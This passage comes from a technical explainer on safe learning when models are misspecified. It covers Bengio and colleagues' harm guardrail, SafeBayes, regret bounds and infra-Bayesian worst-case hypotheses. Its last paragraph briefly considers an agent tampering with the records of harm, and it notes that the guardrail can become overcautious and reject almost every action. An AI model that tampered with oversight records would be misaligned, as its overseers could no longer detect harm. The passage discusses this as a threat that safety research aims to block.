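at all times and for every action. The data may depend on earlier events in any way that the true theory describes. The proof shows that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a chance $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta P(i^*)$, so the theory stays in the set.

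If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-8}$. If its prior probability is zero, no $\alpha$ is small enough.

A nearly true theory may not be an adequate substitute for the true one. Suppose only one theory correctly predicts a harm, but it fits other observations worse than a rival does, by 0.001 nats each. If the two start with equal odds, the odds favor the rival by about 485 million to 1 after 20,000 observations. At $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the guardrail then excludes the theory that predicts the harm.

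With independent observations, belief still settles on the theories nearest the truth in KL divergence, as in the first section, but KL divergence measures average error. If harm is certain in one situation in 10,000 and a theory gives harm a 1% probability there, that mistake adds less than 0.0005 nats to the divergence.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, where an agent earned rewards but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The agent considered 1,024 theories, including the true one. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a moderate $\alpha$, it performed about as well as a simpler rule that averages the predicted harm over all the theories. A 95% guarantee in this game would require an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. Their open problems include how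 to limit this overcaution and how to use partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

### When Bayes does worse than the best model it has

Even if the best available theory is good enough, Bayesian updating may take a very long time to find it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with an ordinary regression problem. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise, and the learner averages over models with up to 50 variables. For a random half of the data points, all the variables and the outcome are exactly zero.

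These points lie exactly where the correct formula predicts, but they have no noise, and every model in the class assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. As data accumulate, the learner favours models with far too many variables, predicts badly and is overconfident. It eventually recovers, but takes much longer with 100 possible variables than with 50. The pattern suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, although Grünwald and van Ommen have not proved this.

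Averaging causes the problem. Complicated models make the same prediction at zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their averaged prediction is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single model can. Bayesian updating gives the models more weight when they fit well as a group, even if each one predicts the outcome badly.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. The *generalised posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

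$$P_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\; P(\text{data} \mid \theta)^\eta.$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\eta = 1$, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. In the first section, a learner that had seen 60 heads in 100 tosses favoured the wrong hypothesis by about 4,700 to 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the odds would have been 68 to 1.

The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ by testing a range of values. For each value, it predicts each data point from the earlier ones and measures how well the individual models predict on average, rather than how well their combined prediction performs. In one version of the experiment, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and needed about twice as many data points as with a correct model, which is reasonable given that half the points carry little information.

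A theorem from Grünwald's earlier work shows that beliefs updated in this way, when averaged over time, concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. The theorem assumes that the prior gives enough weight to candidates near the best one, and that there is a limit on how much more likely an observation can be under one candidate than under another. Regression models with normally distributed noise violate the second assumption, so the theorem does not cover the experiment.

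### Competing with the best expert

Some guarantees for prediction assume nothing about the data. *Embedded Agency* describes Bayesian updating as dividing trust among experts. Each hypothesis $h$ is an expert with initial trust $\pi(h)$, and the learner predicts with the trust-weighted average $P$. Since $P$ includes every expert, it gives any sequence at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. Taking logarithms,

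$$-\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\le\; -\ln h(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

With 1,000 equally trusted experts, the learner's total log loss is at most 6.9 nats more than the best expert's, however long the sequence is and whatever process generates it. The first section described a learner whose belief keeps shifting forever between two wrong biases for a coin. Its total log loss is still at most 0.69 nats more than that of the better of its two hypotheses.

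This guarantee covers log loss on observed data, so it does not contradict Grünwald and van Ommen's results on squared error. *Embedded Agency* also warns that without realizability, estimates of hidden quantities can be bad even if predictions are good. In alignment, a person's reward function is one such quantity.

A similar guarantee exists for actions. In an *adversarial bandit*, the learner picks one of $A$ actions in each of $T$ rounds and sees only the reward for that action. The rewards can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) quotes the best possible regret against the best single action in hindsight as order $\sqrt{AT}$. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, that is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. If there are infinitely many actions, however, the standard bounds assume that rewards depend on the action in some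 regular way, such as linearly, which brings back a form of realizability.

Hindsight is also a weak benchmark, because it ignores how the learner's actions change later rounds. Suppose a shop sells good or shoddy products each day, and customers come only if the previous day's products were good:

| | Good products | Shoddy products |
|---|---|---|
| Customers come | 0.8 | 1 |
| Customers stay away | 0 | 0.2 |

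A shop that always sells shoddy products earns 0.2 a day after the first day. It has no regret, because on each of those days good products would have earned nothing. But a shop that always sold good products would have earned 0.8 a day.

A learner can account for these effects by treating a policy for a whole season as one action, but the number of policies is enormous. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Agnostic policy learning, discussed earlier, is easier because it assumes that the environment follows the same rules in every episode.

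### Hypotheses that are sets

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy describes its purpose as dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it is true if the set contains the real distribution. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

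The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent can learn a property of its environment, such as "every other bit is a 0", even if it can't learn the whole environment. The hypothesis for this property is the set of all distributions over sequences in which every other bit is 0. It doesn't constrain the remaining bits, so it stays true whatever produces them.

Suppose that before each bit, an agent can bet that it will be 1, winning 1.2 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Betting on the even bits always wins. On the odd bits the worst case is a loss of 1, so an infra-Bayesian agent declines those bets. A Bayesian agent that models the odd bits as fair coin flips expects to gain 0.1 from each of them, so it bets every time. Their average winnings per bit are:

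| Odd bits | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| All 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

A Bayesian agent with more hypotheses could learn that the odd bits are all 0, but some other pattern would be outside its class. The infra-Bayesian agent is protected against every pattern, but it gives up half of the available winnings when the odd bits are all 1. If its class also contained the hypothesis that every bit is 1, it could learn to bet on the odd bits too.

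In Kosoy's more practical example, an algorithm controls a city's traffic lights, and drivers go to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is stable, but the split between the two destinations changes with the weather, the films and the lights. The algorithm can learn the expected total and plan for the worst split without modeling what drivers want to do.

### Regret against the worst case

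Appel and Kosoy define a model $M$ as a rule that gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations $o$. An environment is consistent with $M$ if, after every possible history, the real distribution for each action $a$ is in $M(a)$. The environment may choose a different member of the set each time, and its choice may depend on what the agent did earlier. With a known reward function $r$ between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value of an action is

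$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

and the regret over $T$ rounds is the largest value, over all environments consistent with $M$, of

$$T\max_a f^M(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

If every set contains one distribution, this is the usual regret under realizability. Several models can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret for every model in its class does almost as well as the best guarantee from any true model in that class.

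The algorithm makes predictions with a kind of betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the market's predictions stray outside that model's sets, and an extra bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep profiting, and the market's predictions must approach the sets of every true model. The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn high rewards or help distinguish the models.

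The main bounds, up to logarithmic factors, are:

| Setting | Regret over $T$ rounds or episodes |
|---|---|
| Kosoy, linear sets | $\dfrac{R}{s}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{T}$ |
| Appel and Kosoy, linear sets | $\Big(\dfrac1s+1\Big) R\,D_Z\sqrt{D_W T}$ |
| Appel and Kosoy, episodes of $H$ steps | $H\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3 A\,T}$ |

In the first two rows, each set consists of the distributions whose average outcome satisfies $D_W$ linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on $D_Z$ unknown parameters. $R$ grows when the parameters are hard to determine, and $s$ is small when the sets meet the edge of the space of outcomes at a shallow angle. Kosoy also requires the reward to be convex in the outcome and not to change too quickly with it. Appel and Kosoy's version assumes finite sets of actions and observations, but neither bound grows with the number of actions.

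The restriction to equations matters because many natural partial hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this action earns at least 0.7 on average". Kosoy proves that for one family of inequalities in $D$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. Under a bound of order $\sqrt T$, halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. At the lower bound's rate, it takes about 23 times as many if $D = 10$, and about $8 \times 10^{14}$ times as many if $D = 100$.

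### When some model is always true

The bound in the last row applies to *robust Markov decision processes* with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $A$ actions, in which each state-action pair has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. The class contains every such model that allows at least one environment behavior for which the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is at most 1, whatever the agent does.

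This class includes the model that allows everything, which meets the condition because the environment could always give a reward of zero. This model is consistent with any environment that has these states, actions and rewards, so some model in the class is always true. The bound therefore needs no further assumption that the truth is in the class. But this model guarantees only a reward of zero, so the bound is useful only if a more informative model is also true.

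The result is also robust to small errors in a useful model. Suppose that at each step, the real probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from what some distribution in the model's set predicts. Enlarging every set by $\varepsilon$ gives a true model, which is still in the class. Its guaranteed value is at most $2H\varepsilon$ lower than the original model's, which is 0.2 when $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The agent does not need to know $\varepsilon$, because the regret bound holds for every true model at once. The horizon multiplies the error, but no coverage coefficient does.

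A useful model also doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Appel and Kosoy point out that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions, which makes bounds based on pointwise error hard to use. A robust model can allow any outcome outside those regions, and the agent can then plan to stay within them.

### The costs

The first drawback is caution. If a model allows for a disaster after every useful action, an agent following the worst-case rule does nothing useful. The rule can also lead to the wrong action when rounds are too short. If each round in the shop example is one day and the model allows customers to come or stay away, good products guarantee 0 and shoddy ones guarantee 0.2, so the agent sells shoddy products. If each episode lasts a season, a model can include the effect of good products on the next day's customers.

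Achieving these guarantees may take an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy's analysis does not address running time, and Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. The amount of experience required is also a problem. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, reducing regret to 0.1 per episode takes about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A chatbot that treats every possible conversation as a state would need far more.

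Outside the class that includes the model allowing everything, realizability remains as an assumption about sets. It is a weaker assumption, because a set can leave out whatever the designer does not understand, but someone still has to choose sets that are both true and informative. (Quantilizers avoid this assumption, but need a base distribution that is safe to imitate.)

All these bounds take the reward function as given. If a learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one for every action and observation, using it in place of the true reward adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the regret per round, by the same argument as for RLHF. Being accurate on average is again not enough. The reward also depends only on actions and observations, so it cannot directly reflect anything the agent does not observe.

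Bengio and colleagues discuss a related problem in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ would probably still include that theory when an agent first considered tampering, and could block the attempt. This again requires the true theory to have positive prior probability.
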